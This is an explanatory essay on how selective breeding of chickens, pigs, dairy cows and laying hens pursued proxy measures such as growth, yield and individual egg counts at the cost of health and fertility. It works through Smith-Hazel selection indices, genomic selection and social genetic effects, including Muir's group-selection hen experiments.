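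Ascites was long known as a disease of high altitudes, where the air holds less oxygen. From about 1980 it also appeared in broilers at sea level. Large muscles need a lot of oxygen, and in susceptible birds the blood vessels of the lungs may be too small for the blood flow this requires. The right side of the heart must then pump harder until it fails. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a 2026 review, cautions that rapid growth does not inevitably lead to heart failure. Indeed, most birds survived to slaughter age even in the worst-affected groups. Breeders therefore have room to select for sounder hearts among fast-growing birds.

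The parents of broilers carry the same genes for growth and appetite as their offspring, but they must stay alive and fertile long after those offspring have gone to slaughter. Rauw and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers force-fed day-old chicks from two lines, one selected for high weight and the other for low weight. The low-weight chicks could take 150 per cent more feed than they chose to eat. The high-weight chicks could take no more at all, which suggests that they were already eating as much as their guts could hold. Hens in the high-weight line later laid more eggs than those in the low-weight line, but 17.1 per cent of their eggs were defective, compared with 2.4 per cent in the low-weight line.

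Farmers therefore limit the weight of breeding birds, mainly by rationing their feed. The genes that make the offspring profitable thus leave the parents hungry, and a producer who records only the growth and feed use of birds sold for meat won't see this hunger. Turkey breeders had a similar problem when males became so heavy that they injured the hens during mating. They switched entirely to artificial insemination, which let them keep selecting for weight.

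### Pigs

Pig farmers commonly target the number of pigs weaned per sow per year and feed conversion (the kilograms of feed per kilogram of growth). Todd Thurman, a pig consultant writing for Swine Web, treats both as examples of Goodhart's law. He gives no data, but he describes what happens on the farms he advises and explains why each target is tempting.

The first target counts a weak weaned piglet the same as a strong one and leaves out how many years the sow will last. Thurman argues that this has encouraged breeders and farmers, especially in Europe, to aim for litters larger than a sow can handle. Piglets in larger litters are lighter on average, and light piglets die more often and grow less well. Once the farmer has paid for extra labour and milk substitute, the sixteenth piglet may add less profit than the tenth, or even lose money.

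Pig litters have grown since the 1990s, by about one piglet every five years according to Douhard and colleagues. *Research in Reproduction* says that selection for large litters has led to more runts and more disease before birth, and concludes that litter size alone is not a sufficient measure. Good care can save many small piglets, so the number that die depends on management as well as breeding. A bonus for low mortality can also distort the count, because it gives workers a reason to record deaths as stillbirths.

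A farmer can improve feed conversion by using pigs that eat less. Thurman says too much attention to this figure has produced pigs with poor appetites that grow slowly and cope badly with disease or heat. He thinks the figure gets too much attention partly because its value is easy to calculate, whereas the value of faster growth depends on a farm's barn space.

National records up to the mid-1990s show no general loss of growth. In the Norwegian test results that Rauw and colleagues reproduce, feed per kilogram of gain fell from 3.24 to 2.26 kg while daily growth rose from 629 to 962 g. Breeders there improved both traits together, so slow growth is a risk of selecting too heavily on feed conversion, but not inevitable.

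The effect on litters depends on how breeders define efficiency. Rauw and colleagues cite an experiment in which pigs selected for low feed intake had smaller and lighter litters than unselected pigs. In two experiments, Douhard and colleagues found that pigs selected for low *residual feed intake* had larger litters. Residual feed intake is the amount an animal eats beyond what its growth and fatness would predict. Low total intake can simply mean a poor appetite, whereas residual intake is adjusted for growth.

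Leg problems also increased in one experiment on lean growth. Selected boars gained 861 g a day and 41.5 per cent of them had weak hind legs, compared with 777 g and 28.1 per cent for unselected boars. The effect was smaller in young females. Another experiment produced lines that grew at very different rates and found no significant effect on the soundness of the front legs.

Selection can look safer than it was when an analysis leaves out culled animals. Rauw and colleagues describe an analysis of whether sows selected for fast growth and low fat took longer to produce their next litter. Among sows that produced one, there was no clear genetic relationship between the selected traits and the time to the next litter. But farmers had culled some sows after weaning as part of normal herd management, probably because they failed to come back into heat. When the researchers counted these as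 slow breeders, the relationship became consistently unfavourable.

### Whether cheap protein was the goal

Producers can reply that they wanted cheap, efficient protein and got it. Americans ate about four times as much chicken per person in 2005 as in 1950. Raising slower-growing birds would also take more feed, and growing that feed takes land and money. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that a broiler taking 56 days to reach 2.2 kg would need 27 per cent more feed energy than a current bird, which reaches that weight in under 35 days.

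For broilers, this reply is hard to fault on production grounds. At the Alberta weights, 100 chicks of the 1957 strain would give about 90 kg of live chicken at 56 days if they all survived. If a tenth of the 2005 chicks died, the remaining 90 would still give about 380 kg. A producer can lose more birds and still get far more meat, so growth rate remains a good proxy for what the producer wants, although most of the harm falls on the birds.

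The reply is weaker for dairy cows, because when a cow doesn't conceive, the farmer pays for more inseminations and may have to cull her early. Van Marle-Köster and Visser call fertility the most important trait in all livestock species, and say that breeders neglected traits like it in favour of growth and yield. Growth and yield were easier to record and responded faster to selection. In the United States, breeders had no official genetic evaluation of daughters' pregnancy rates until 2003. So for much of the period, the loss of fertility was a proxy failure by the industry's own standards.

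Breeders' ignorance of the harm to fertility is easier to excuse in the early decades than in the later ones. Humblot notes that in the 1970s, when reproductive performance was still acceptable, researchers were already concerned about how fertility was inherited and how it related to milk production. France introduced routine genetic evaluation for fertility only in 2000. Selecting for a broader set of traits has since given breeders a way to slow or reverse the decline, but they had good reason to look for one much earlier.

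Welfare scientists do not dispute that selection made meat cheaper, but they argue that the goal should also include the animals' health. The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU, applied this view to turkeys in *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026). Its experts link an overemphasis on body weight and breast meat to unfavourable genetic correlations with health and welfare. Farmers now limit breeding males to as little as 80 per cent of the feed they would otherwise eat, and the experts advise against this restriction. They are unsure how common or severe the resulting hunger is, and suggest adding insoluble fibre so that the birds can eat more without gaining as much weight.

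Fibre eases the birds' hunger but does not change their genes for rapid growth. To address those, Nielsen and colleagues recommend that breeders put more emphasis on leg health and less on weight gain. Breeders would have to give up some growth for the birds' sake, even where faster growth would still be profitable.

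## Selection indices and genomic selection

Breeders slowed the decline in fertility and health mainly by selecting on several traits at once. They rank animals by a *selection index*, a weighted sum of measurements, so a cow that conceives quickly can outrank one that gives slightly more milk. A standard calculation gives the best weights, but someone first has to decide what each trait is worth, and the result depends heavily on how well farms record each trait.

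### Calculating the weights

The statistician H. Fairfield Smith worked out the method for plants in 1936, and the American animal breeder Lanoy Hazel applied it to livestock in 1943. The breeder starts by writing down the goal as a sum:

H = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …

Each g is the animal's breeding value for one trait, and each a is the value of one more unit of that trait. Nobody can observe breeding values directly, so the breeder ranks animals on their records instead:

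I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a record, expressed as a deviation from the average, and the b's are the weights to find. The best weights bring I as close as possible to H. If breeding values are independent of the animals' circumstances, the average squared gap between the two is

a′Ga − 2b′Ga + b′Pb

Here G is a table of the genetic variances and covariances of the traits, P is the same table for the records, and a′ and b′ are the lists a and b written as rows. The gap is smallest where its derivative with respect to b is zero, which gives Pb = Ga, or

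b = P⁻¹Ga

The breeder takes the value of each trait, adjusts it for the genes that trait shares with the others, and then discounts each record for noise and overlap with the other records. With a single trait, the formula reduces to multiplying the record by the trait's heritability and value.

For a two-trait case, take the cows from the earlier example and count fertility as days saved. The heritabilities were 0.3 for milk and 0.04 for fertility, the standard deviations 1,000 kg and 60 days, and the correlation between the traits −0.3 in the genes and 0.05 in the records. Suppose a kilogram of milk is worth 10 cents after feed costs and a day saved is worth $3. One standard deviation is then worth $100 for milk and $180 for fertility, and Pb = Ga becomes a pair of equations:

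b₁ + 0.05b₂ = 0.30 × 100 − 0.033 × 180 = 24.1

0.05b₁ + b₂ = −0.033 × 100 + 0.04 × 180 = 3.9

The solution is b₁ = 23.9 and b₂ = 2.7. In the original units, the index gives a weight of 2.4 cents to each kilogram of milk and 4.5 cents to each day saved. The weight on a day saved is far below its value of $3 because one cow's time to conception is a poor guide to her genes.

The expected change in each trait is iGb/√(b′Pb), where i is the selection intensity. If the breeder keeps the top 5 per cent of cows by this index, their breeding values are about 600 kg better than average for milk and 3.5 days worse for fertility. Selecting on milk alone would make them 620 kg better and 4.1 days worse. The index therefore only slightly reduces the decline in fertility, even though the breeder has put a good price on it.

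### Better records, and other kinds of index

Daughters' records help much more. The next table applies the same prices to bulls, each with 100 daughters that have milk records. It shows how far the breeding values of the top 5 per cent of bulls differ from the average. (Their calves inherit half of the difference.)

| Selection method | Daughters with fertility records | Milk (kg) | Time to conception | Value |
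|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk alone | none needed | +1,060 | 7.0 days longer | $85 |
| Smith-Hazel index | 7 | +1,040 | 5.8 days longer | $87 |
| Smith-Hazel index | 100 | +920 | 1.6 days shorter | $97 |
| Restricted index | 7 | +670 | no change | $67 |
| Restricted index | 100 | +960 | no change | $96 |
| Desired-gains index | 100 | +710 | 7.1 days shorter | $92 |

The two Smith-Hazel rows use identical prices. The selected bulls improve fertility when all 100 daughters have fertility records, but make it considerably worse when only seven do, because the calculation gives little weight to a trait with so few records. A breeding company could therefore publish sensible prices for the traits and still breed less fertile cows.

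A *restricted index* prevents this by holding a trait constant. The breeder maximises the gain in H while keeping the expected change in fertility, one row of Gb, at zero. In the example this costs almost nothing when fertility records are plentiful, but with records on seven daughters it costs $20 of the $87, because the breeder must weight a very noisy figure heavily.

With a *desired-gains index*, the breeder chooses the proportions in which the traits should improve and solves for the weights that produce them. If d is the list of desired gains, then b = G⁻¹d. In the last row of the table, the desired gains are one day saved per 100 kg of milk. This method is convenient for traits with no market price, such as an animal's comfort, but it still implies a price for them. The Smith-Hazel formula would produce the same index if a day saved were worth about $4.80 instead of $3. A breeder who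 chooses desired gains should work out these implied prices, since nobody may be willing to defend them.

None of these indices directly protects a trait that breeders don't record. For a long time, breeders didn't record heat tolerance in dairy cows. In their 2023 talk *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, Misztal and Lourenco gave its genetic correlation with production as about −0.4, which researchers estimated by matching milk records with weather station data. In the 2010s, farms dealt with the heat by installing better sprinklers and fans. When fertility still suffered and cows ready to breed were hard to spot, farms used hormones to time insemination. Selection for fertility and survival offset part of the genetic decline in heat tolerance, so a broad index can partly protect a trait it doesn't include.

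### What happened to dairy fertility

Norway added fertility to its national index in 1972, according to Weller, Gershoni and Ezra (2022), in *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production in the Age of Genomics*. The index measured fertility as the share of heifers that did not need another insemination within 56 days of the first. This share is a proxy for fertility, because farmers also don't re-inseminate heifers that have died or gone to slaughter. Using heifers avoids one bias, since farmers cannot yet cull them for low milk yield.

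The United States took much longer, adding productive life, a measure of how long cows stay in the herd, to its main index in 1994 and daughter pregnancy rate in 2003. The latter is the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that conceive in each 21-day period. By then, selection for milk had been reducing the fertility of Holsteins for decades, as the Minnesota herd showed. Misztal and Lourenco (2024), in *Potential negative effects of genomic selection*, say that adding such secondary traits to the indices stopped those traits from getting worse. Daughter pregnancy rate and productive life later showed some of the strongest responses to genomic selection, according to *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds*. Timed insemination became common in the same period, so the index may not account for all the improvements seen on farms.

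Israel has the clearest figures. In 2000, its breeders added conception status to their selection index, defined as 100 divided by the number of inseminations a cow needs to conceive. Vets there check nearly all inseminated cows for pregnancy after 60 days, and the evaluation includes estimates for cows culled before conceiving, so culling should distort these records less than most. Weller and colleagues' figures imply that the average breeding value for conception status fell by about 1.1 points between cows born in 1981 and those born in 2000, then rose by 2.9 points by 2018.

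The cows' actual average conception status still fell, from 55.6 for cows born in 1983 to 46.5 for those born in 2018, or from roughly 1.8 inseminations per conception to 2.2. If the breeding values are right, something other than additive genetic merit made conception harder, and better genes only limited the decline. A farmer who judged the index by the herd's conception rate would think it had failed.

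Weller and colleagues also compared actual genetic gains with those the index formula predicted. Gains were larger than predicted for fertility, udder health and especially *herd life* (the time from first calving to culling), but smaller for milk, fat and protein. One reason is that farmers choose fertile bulls more often than the official weights imply. Natural selection also favours fertile cows.

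### How genomic selection works

*Genomic selection* means choosing parents by breeding values predicted from DNA markers. Breeders assemble a *reference population*, a large group of animals with both DNA tests and recorded traits, and estimate how each marker relates to each trait. They can then test a newborn calf and add up the estimated effects of its markers to predict its breeding values. The UK Animal Welfare Committee's *Opinion on breeding and breeding technologies in commercial livestock agriculture* (2026) notes that breeders can now assess a bull before puberty. Previously they had to wait several years for his daughters to produce milk.

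The *generation interval* is the average age of a selected animal's parents at its birth, and dividing the response per generation by it gives the gain per year. According to the review of Tunisian herds, the interval for sires in the United States fell from seven years to less than two and a half. At the same response per generation, this would nearly triple both the yearly gain and the yearly decline in any unfavourably correlated trait that the index leaves out.

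Prediction is not equally accurate for all traits. A standard formula, which Misztal and Gowane (2025), in *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity*, also use, estimates the correlation between predicted and true breeding values as

accuracy = √(Nh² / (Nh² + M))

where N is the number of animals in the reference population and M is the number of chunks of chromosome that the population inherits more or less independently. M is about 15,000 in Holsteins and 5,000 in pigs and chickens. A trait with low heritability thus needs many more records to reach the same accuracy.

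This is the basis of Misztal and Lourenco's main concern. In their talk, they estimated that breeders have about one fertility record per production record in cattle, one per 15 in pigs and one per 200 in laying hens. To see the effect of these ratios, suppose a breeder has 100,000 growth records, heritability is 0.3 for growth and 0.05 for fertility, and M is 5,000 throughout.

| Fertility records per growth record | Accuracy for growth | Accuracy for fertility |
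|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 1/15 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 1/200 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Dairy results support the favourable end of this range. *Revolutionize livestock breeding in the future* reports that genomic selection raised the yearly genetic gain in American milk yields by 50 to 100 per cent and tripled or quadrupled the gains in some traits with low heritability. The gains in those traits started from a low base, and dairy farms record fertility for most of their cows. Genomic selection could have a very different effect in pigs.

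Misztal and Lourenco compared selection for growth and for fewer piglets born dead in an example herd of 1,000 sows per generation, each with 15 piglets, over four generations. Every piglet can provide a growth record, but each litter provides only one count of piglets born dead. Growth improves by 0.65 standard deviations per generation, and the number born dead by 0.02. With heritabilities of 0.3 for growth and 0.05 for the number born dead, an unfavourable genetic correlation of less than 0.1 between the two traits would be enough to cancel the smaller gain.

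Recording may be less lopsided in practice. *Changes in genetic parameters of fitness and growth traits under genomic selection* describes a set of pig data with 21,230 counts of piglets born dead and 144,717 growth records, a ratio of about one to seven.

### Whether the repair is failing

In *Potential negative effects of genomic selection*, Misztal and Lourenco explain how a trait like fertility could start to decline again. The trend a farmer sees combines three effects. Selection for production lowers fertility, including fertility in the index raises it, and better management raises it further. Genomic selection speeds up the genetic changes but doesn't improve management. Suppose breeding lowers a herd's health score by 3 points per decade and better care raises it by 4. The farmer sees a slow improvement. If breeding goes twice as fast, it lowers the score by 6 points while care still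 adds 4, and the farmer sees the herd's health get worse.

Their list of current problems includes poorer sow survival, worse feet and legs in beef cattle, short teats and more calf deaths in dairy herds, and weaker disease resistance in several species. Their talk draws these examples from "informal industry reports", which can't show how common the problems are or whether genomic selection caused them. The Animal Welfare Committee doesn't settle either question, but it warns that harmful side effects could now spread quickly across countries and finds that hardly anyone seems to be assessing them. Breeding companies hold most of the relevant data, and much of their work never appears in scientific journals.

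The argument is strongest for traits that breeders seldom record and weakest for dairy fertility, which has improved genetically under the new methods. Misztal and Lourenco make the same distinction and expect more trouble in pigs and chickens than in dairy cattle. They advise breeders to look for declining traits, record them and add them to the index. For traits that are hard to record, they suggest a general measure such as survival, which reflects many kinds of ill health but doesn't identify the cause.

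Simulations in *Genomic-Based Optimum Contribution in Conservation and Genetic Improvement Programs* suggest that combining an index with limits on how much each parent contributes to the next generation can slow or even stop the decline in fitness while production still improves. This held even when most animals had no fitness record. A researcher quoted in Wageningen University & Research's *The long term effects of genomic selection* found that a broad index also spreads selection over more of the genome, which reduces the risk of losing genetic variation.

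### Correlations that change under selection

The formula b = P⁻¹Ga treats G as fixed, but selection changes it. The loss of genetic variance mentioned earlier comes partly from the *Bulmer effect*. Hidalgo Moreno (2021), in *Changes in Genetic Parameters and Accuracy of Genomic Selection*, explains that in this effect, selection makes favourable variants at one place in the genome tend to occur with unfavourable ones elsewhere. An animal with an unfavourable variant can still pass the cut-off if it has enough favourable ones. Chromosome reshuffling undoes about half of this pattern each generation, and further selection restores it.

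Selection on an index can also make two traits negatively correlated, even if they don't compete for energy. Suppose milk yield and fertility had no genetic correlation, and a breeder who knew every breeding value exactly kept the top 5 per cent of animals on an equally weighted sum of the two. The correlation among the chosen parents would be about −0.76, because most would be chosen for being outstanding in one trait or the other. Among their offspring it would still be about −0.27. Selection can therefore create part of the trade-off that breeders later use the index to manage.

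Shared genes can prolong the conflict. Variants that improve both traits spread quickly and may end up in every animal, after which they no longer cause variation. That leaves the variants that help one trait and harm the other. Ghiasi and Ghavi Hossein-Zadeh (2026), in *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures*, simulated 50 generations of selection on milk and fertility. When they used only markers with opposite effects on the two traits, the correlation moved from −0.60 to −0.93 or from −0.55 to −1, depending on which trait the markers favoured. Selecting on markers that were good for both traits steadily improved both, but milk rose less than half as fast as under selection for milk alone. The simulation leaves out environmental effects and treats all markers as independent, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not how quickly it works in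 a real herd.

Hidalgo, Tsuruta and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in genetic parameters for fitness and growth traits in pigs under genomic selection*, followed growth and fitness traits, such as litter size and litter survival, in a commercial pig population. According to Hidalgo Moreno's thesis, heritability fell over ten years by about half for growth and a quarter for fitness. Genetic correlations between growth and fitness that were negative at the start became more negative, while positive ones remained stable. Misztal and Gowane put the increase in antagonism between a growth trait and a fitness trait at 50 per cent. They add that including DNA data in the analysis made the shift in the correlations look smaller and the fall in heritability look larger.

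Not all other populations have behaved this way. In broilers, heritabilities fell but genetic correlations showed no major change (American Society of Animal Science [ASAS], 2024). In Israeli Holsteins, Weller and colleagues found that heritabilities stayed level or rose over about 30 years, and that the genetic correlation between protein yield and conception stayed between −0.37 and −0.38. However, Israel began genomic selection only in 2015, and the cows in this comparison were born by 2016. These data show that conventional selection need not change G much, but not whether the same is true of genomic selection, which is faster.

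A 2025 preprint, *Trajectories of genetic correlations in populations under selection*, compares theory with 30 years of records from French Holsteins. In the theory, selection on several traits weakens positive correlations and makes unrelated traits negatively correlated. Correlations that are already negative can move either way, depending on the weight given to each trait, the selection intensity and the starting point. Correlations did change in the French cows, in traits that included milk yield, udder health and conception rate. A new measure, calculated for each bull from his daughters' breeding values, matched the theory better than ordinary correlations across the population did. The preprint presents this as a sign that the new measure is less biased, but this is weak evidence because the theory was itself being tested.

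The relationship between a trait and the breeding goal can also change as production rises. Misztal and Gowane describe how thin Holsteins used to tend to have longer productive lives, because fat cows put their feed into fat instead of milk and farmers were likely to cull them. Once yields were higher, cows needed those fat reserves, and thin cows tended to have shorter productive lives. A breeder who kept using thinness as a proxy for durability would eventually have been selecting for less durable cows.

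### Keeping the index up to date

Outdated figures can badly mislead a breeder. In the bull example, suppose the genetic correlation between milk and days saved moves from −0.3 to −0.45, the same proportional change as in the pigs. A breeder using the old index expects fertility to improve by 1.6 days, but it gets worse by 1.9. If the breeder recalculated the weights at the same prices, fertility would still get worse, by 2.2 days. But the breeder would expect the decline, and could raise the price on fertility or impose a restriction.

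Estimating G for recent animals is difficult because the usual methods cannot cope with so much DNA data. One earlier broiler analysis took several months of computing for a few traits. Misztal and Gowane propose a shortcut. They predict the breeding values of the newest generation from older animals, and measure the correlation c between these predictions and the new generation's actual records. Dividing c by h gives the accuracy of the predictions. The formula with N and M gives the accuracy as well, so the two expressions must be equal, and solving for heritability gives

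h² = ½(c² + √(c⁴ + 4c²M/N))

Breeders can estimate the genetic correlation between two traits in a similar way, by comparing predictions for one with records of the other. They can repeat this each generation to track how the correlation changes.

On simulated data from 240,000 animals, the method estimated heritabilities to within 0.02 of their true values. Its estimates of genetic correlations were within 0.05 of the true values when production breeding values were used to predict fitness records, and within 0.15 when fitness breeding values were used to predict production records. The method took about 30 minutes, compared with 40 hours for a standard method. When Misztal and Gowane applied it to real broiler data, they estimated the heritability of growth at 0.14, although earlier work on the data had assumed 0.30. The company that supplied the data now uses 0.13.

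Gowane, Hidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection*, tested the method over ten simulated generations. The method tracked the falling heritability of production closely, but with only 5,000 animals per generation it overestimated the heritability of fitness. This is a drawback because the traits most at risk typically have few records and low heritability. Fitness declined in these simulations because the researchers built in a correlation that worsened every generation, so the decline is not evidence about real animals.

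### Climate targets and the choice of weights

Even with better estimates of G, a breeder still has to decide what a day of a cow's health is worth compared with a litre of milk or a kilogram of methane. British dairy farmers already have a choice of indices. The Profitable Lifetime Index ranks animals by lifetime profit and includes lameness and udder infections, while the EcoFeed index favours cows that use less feed and have a smaller environmental impact.

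Many proposals for cutting livestock emissions recommend fast-growing or high-yielding animals, because they produce more food per unit of gas emitted. In April 2026 the Animal Welfare Committee, which advises the UK's governments, warned that focusing on this "single metric" could skew breeding programmes that try to balance production with health.

The bull example shows how this could happen without anyone lowering the value of fertility. If a climate policy raises the value of a kilogram of milk from 10 to 15 cents, the best index lengthens the time to conception by 1.8 days instead of shortening it by 1.6. A well-designed climate index would avoid at least part of this because, as the committee says, fertile, healthy and long-lived animals also reduce emissions, since farms need fewer replacements. An index that includes the climate benefit of milk but not of fertility gives the wrong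 figure for emissions, apart from any harm to the cows.

The committee says that nobody yet knows how selecting directly for low methane affects a cow's welfare. Microbes in her rumen, the large first chamber of her stomach, release hydrogen as they break down fibre, and too much hydrogen can be dangerous or even fatal. Other microbes turn the hydrogen into methane, which she burps out. A low-methane cow may have a different rumen, different microbes or different eating habits. The committee does not claim to have found harm, but it calls for research and recommends that every assessment of sustainability include measures of welfare.

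Restaurant chains have used the climate argument against slower-growing chickens. KFC, Nando's, Wagamama and Burger King have withdrawn from the Better Chicken Commitment, a pledge to use such breeds. AgNavigator's *Redefining 'sustainable'* quotes Nando's as saying that the switch "would almost double the carbon footprint" because the birds need more feed, space and time. Slower-growing birds do need more feed, but a near doubling is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate of 27 per cent more feed energy. Extra space and heating would have to account for most of the rest. Even an accurate carbon figure would not settle how much extra carbon is acceptable to spare a bird from lameness.

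Welfare is at a disadvantage in these disputes because breeders have few measurements of it. The committee found that people in the industry often treated good health as the same as good welfare, and that there was little evidence on animals' behaviour or emotional state. A breeder could assign a high economic value to a hen's contentment, but without records that reflect it, the Smith-Hazel formula would give it a weight of almost zero.

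## Egg laying in shared cages: when the best individuals harm the group

Egg farmers sell the output of whole cages, so a hen's own egg count is only a proxy for what she adds to the farm. The proxy fails if she gains by injuring the hens around her. Hens in groups may peck out each other's feathers, and some go on to wound, kill and eat their cage-mates. Farmers limit the damage by trimming beaks. In *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1994), Ian Duncan of the University of Guelph said trimming is very painful for the birds.

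William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, explains in ProSocial World's interview *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016) that nobody could tell which hen in a shared cage had laid an egg. Commercial breeders therefore tested hens in single cages. This gave them accurate counts for each hen, but a hen that lives alone has no others to peck, so the breeders could not see how she would affect the others in a farm cage.

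They could instead have watched the hens and counted pecks. In one experiment, three generations of selection on these counts significantly reduced feather pecking. But watching enough hens takes far too long for a commercial programme, and counting pecks doesn't capture the effect of the victim's own genes on her survival.

### Direct and social effects

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, set out a model that avoids the need to watch the birds. It splits a hen's breeding value in two. Her *direct effect*, A(d), is what her genes do to her own record. Her *social genetic effect*, A(s), is what they do to the record of each cage-mate. In a cage of n hens, a hen's record is

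P = A(d) + (the sum of A(s) over her n − 1 cage-mates) + E

where E is everything that the hens do not inherit. Her genes affect her own record once and other hens' records n − 1 times, so her *total breeding value* is

T = A(d) + (n − 1)A(s)

Suppose a breeder picks the hens with the best individual records from cages of unrelated birds. The flock's average then changes by

R = i × [σ²(d) + (n − 1)cov(d,s)] / σ(P)

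where i is the selection intensity, σ²(d) is the variance of the direct effects, cov(d,s) is their covariance with the social effects, and σ(P) is the standard deviation of the records. With one hen per cage, this is the ordinary breeder's equation. In a shared cage, the response has the same sign as the sum in square brackets, which can be negative.

Take a cage of nine, a direct variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.2. The sum is 1 + 8 × (−0.2) = −0.6, so selecting the best layers lowers the flock's output. In terms of eggs, a hen whose genes add ten eggs to her own yearly count takes, on average, two from each of her eight cage-mates. Once the whole flock descends from such hens, each hen gains ten eggs and loses sixteen. In a cage of four, the same genes would still raise output, because the sum would be +0.4. (The danger need not grow in step with the size of the cage, because a hen probably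 does less harm to each cage-mate in a larger group.)

The breeder would see no sign of this problem in farm records. Hens with high counts come, on average, from cages with high totals, partly because all the hens in a peaceful cage can lay well. The covariance between a hen's count and her cage's total equals the variance of the total divided by n, which cannot be negative. This is a case of causal Goodhart because the two figures rise together in the records even when breeding for one lowers the other.

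Housing sisters together can change the result. A hen with genes for pecking then tends to have cage-mates with the same genes, and their pecking lowers her own record. If r is the relatedness of the cage-mates, the sum in square brackets becomes

r·σ²(T) + (1 − r)[σ²(d) + (n − 1)cov(d,s)]

The first term, which contains the variance of the total breeding values, cannot be negative. If the social effects in the example have a variance of 0.1, σ²(T) is 4.2. The sum then rises from −0.6 for unrelated hens to +0.6 for half-sisters (r = 0.25) and +1.8 for full sisters (r = 0.5).

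Breeders can also use *group selection*, keeping or rejecting whole cages according to each cage's average. In *multilevel selection*, they rank each animal on its own record plus g times the sum of its cage-mates' records. Setting g to 0 gives individual selection, and setting it to 1 gives group selection.

Ellen and colleagues used published estimates for hens with a cannibalism problem to predict how many days of survival one generation of selection would add, at a selection intensity of 1:

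| Hens and method | Unrelated cage-mates | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purebred, best individuals | +9.7 | +12.6 | +15.5 |
| Purebred, best cages | +9.6 | +16.1 | +22.1 |
| Crossbred, best individuals | −8.1 | 0.0 | +8.1 |
| Crossbred, best cages | +10.5 | +17.5 | +24.1 |

Individual selection backfires only in the crossbreds, which are the hens that farms use. Their genetic correlation between direct and social effects was between −0.37 and −0.83, which suggests that the longest-lived hens tended to survive at the expense of others. In the purebreds, the correlation did not differ significantly from zero. Other species can show the opposite pattern. Mink that bite more also get bitten more, with a correlation of 0.90, so selecting the least bitten mink would also produce animals that bite less.

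Competition is complete for a trait such as winning fights, because every fight has one winner and one loser. Selection therefore cannot raise the average win rate.

### Muir's hens

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes a programme he began in 1982 with White Leghorns. He housed the daughters of each sire together in cages of nine, left their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each family as a group. For comparison, he maintained an unselected line in single-bird cages.

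In generation 2, 68 per cent of the selected line died within a year. By generation 6 the figure was 8.8 per cent, about the same as the 9.1 per cent among unselected hens that lived alone. Average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days. Eggs per hen housed, an average that includes the hens that died, rose from 91 to 237, and egg weight did not change.

Most of the extra eggs came from more hens surviving. Survival doubled, while the daily laying rate rose by less than a third, from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 living hens. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, but the laying rate kept rising after that. Muir concluded that group selection might make beak trimming unnecessary.

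The speed of the improvement surprised him. In the first few generations, the flock's gain was larger than the chosen families' lead over the average. Under the ordinary breeder's equation, this would require a heritability above 1, which is impossible. The model with social effects can explain the gain because each hen inherits a better constitution and also lives with gentler hens.

Changes in conditions could have contributed to the fall in mortality. The unselected hens lived alone, so their survival could not be used to check whether shared cages had become safer for all hens. Cannibalism is very sensitive to the environment. Ellen and colleagues describe a later experiment in which survival differed by 20 per cent between hens of the same generation at two locations.

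A comparison after seven generations of selection helps to rule this out. Hens from the selected line, the unselected line and a commercial strain lived in the same kind of shared cage, all with untrimmed beaks. The selected hens had better plumage than the other two groups and weighed about the same. A companion paper on behaviour, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), reports that the selected hens also fought less than the unselected line they came from, and that the commercial hens fought most.

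### The popular version

A more dramatic version of the experiment is much better known. In ProSocial World's version, Muir also bred from the most productive hen in each cage, and within several generations this produced a strain of "psychopaths". Six of the nine hens in one cage were dead, and the three survivors had plucked each other bare. ScienceBlog's *Evolution Is Not Just About Survival of the Fittest Individual* repeats the story. The management writer Margaret Heffernan told it to a wide audience in a 2015 TED talk, calling the aggressive birds "superchickens". Muir said in Purdue Alumnus' *Down with the Pecking Order* that she had given the name to the wrong hens, because the "super breed" was the one in which all the birds got along.

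The abstracts of the two 1996 papers describe a different design, with a group-selected line, an unselected control and, in Craig and Muir's paper, a commercial strain. Neither mentions a line bred from the best hen in each cage, which would have been hard to produce because, by Muir's account, nobody could tell which hen in a cage had laid an egg.

Muir has nevertheless supported the popular version. In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) write that the hen research "directly compared" individual and group selection from the same base population, and that individual selection worsened survival. They cite the 1996 work for this, but Ellen and colleagues, who include Muir, describe that work as a comparison with control and commercial lines.

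The violent hens were probably the commercial strain. In 1994 Muir told The Christian Science Monitor that he had put 12 commercial birds and 12 of his own in cages without trimming their beaks. After about 30 weeks, 40 per cent of the commercial birds had died, compared with 4 per cent of his. Neither percentage is possible with 12 birds, so the figures presumably cover several cages. When he presented the work at a conference, the company that had bred the commercial birds was outraged that he had tested them in full light with intact beaks.

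The deaths fit the theory if that company had selected hens on their records in single cages, as Muir says was usual. But the commercial strain had different ancestors from Muir's line, so its aggression may not have come from individual selection. The experiment is good evidence that group selection can produce hens that live together safely, but much weaker evidence that selecting the best individual layers produces hens that kill others.

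### Quail

Muir's experiments with Japanese quail compared the two methods on birds from the same stock. In the first experiment, published in 2005, he kept quail in groups of 16 and selected for body weight at 43 days. He chose the parents of one line by their total breeding values and those of the other by their direct effects alone. After six generations, according to Ellen and colleagues, the line selected on total breeding values was significantly heavier and had slightly lower mortality. The line selected on direct effects had become slightly, but not significantly, lighter, and more of its birds died.

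In the second experiment, Muir and colleagues estimated breeding values for both lines with the same standard method, which had no term for social effects, and varied only the housing. In one line, the 16 birds in each cage had the same sire, while in the other, no two birds in a cage shared a sire. Every cage got 240 g of feed once a day in a short trough, so the birds had reason to compete. A bird that died before weighing was recorded as weighing zero, so the data included part of the harm from fighting.

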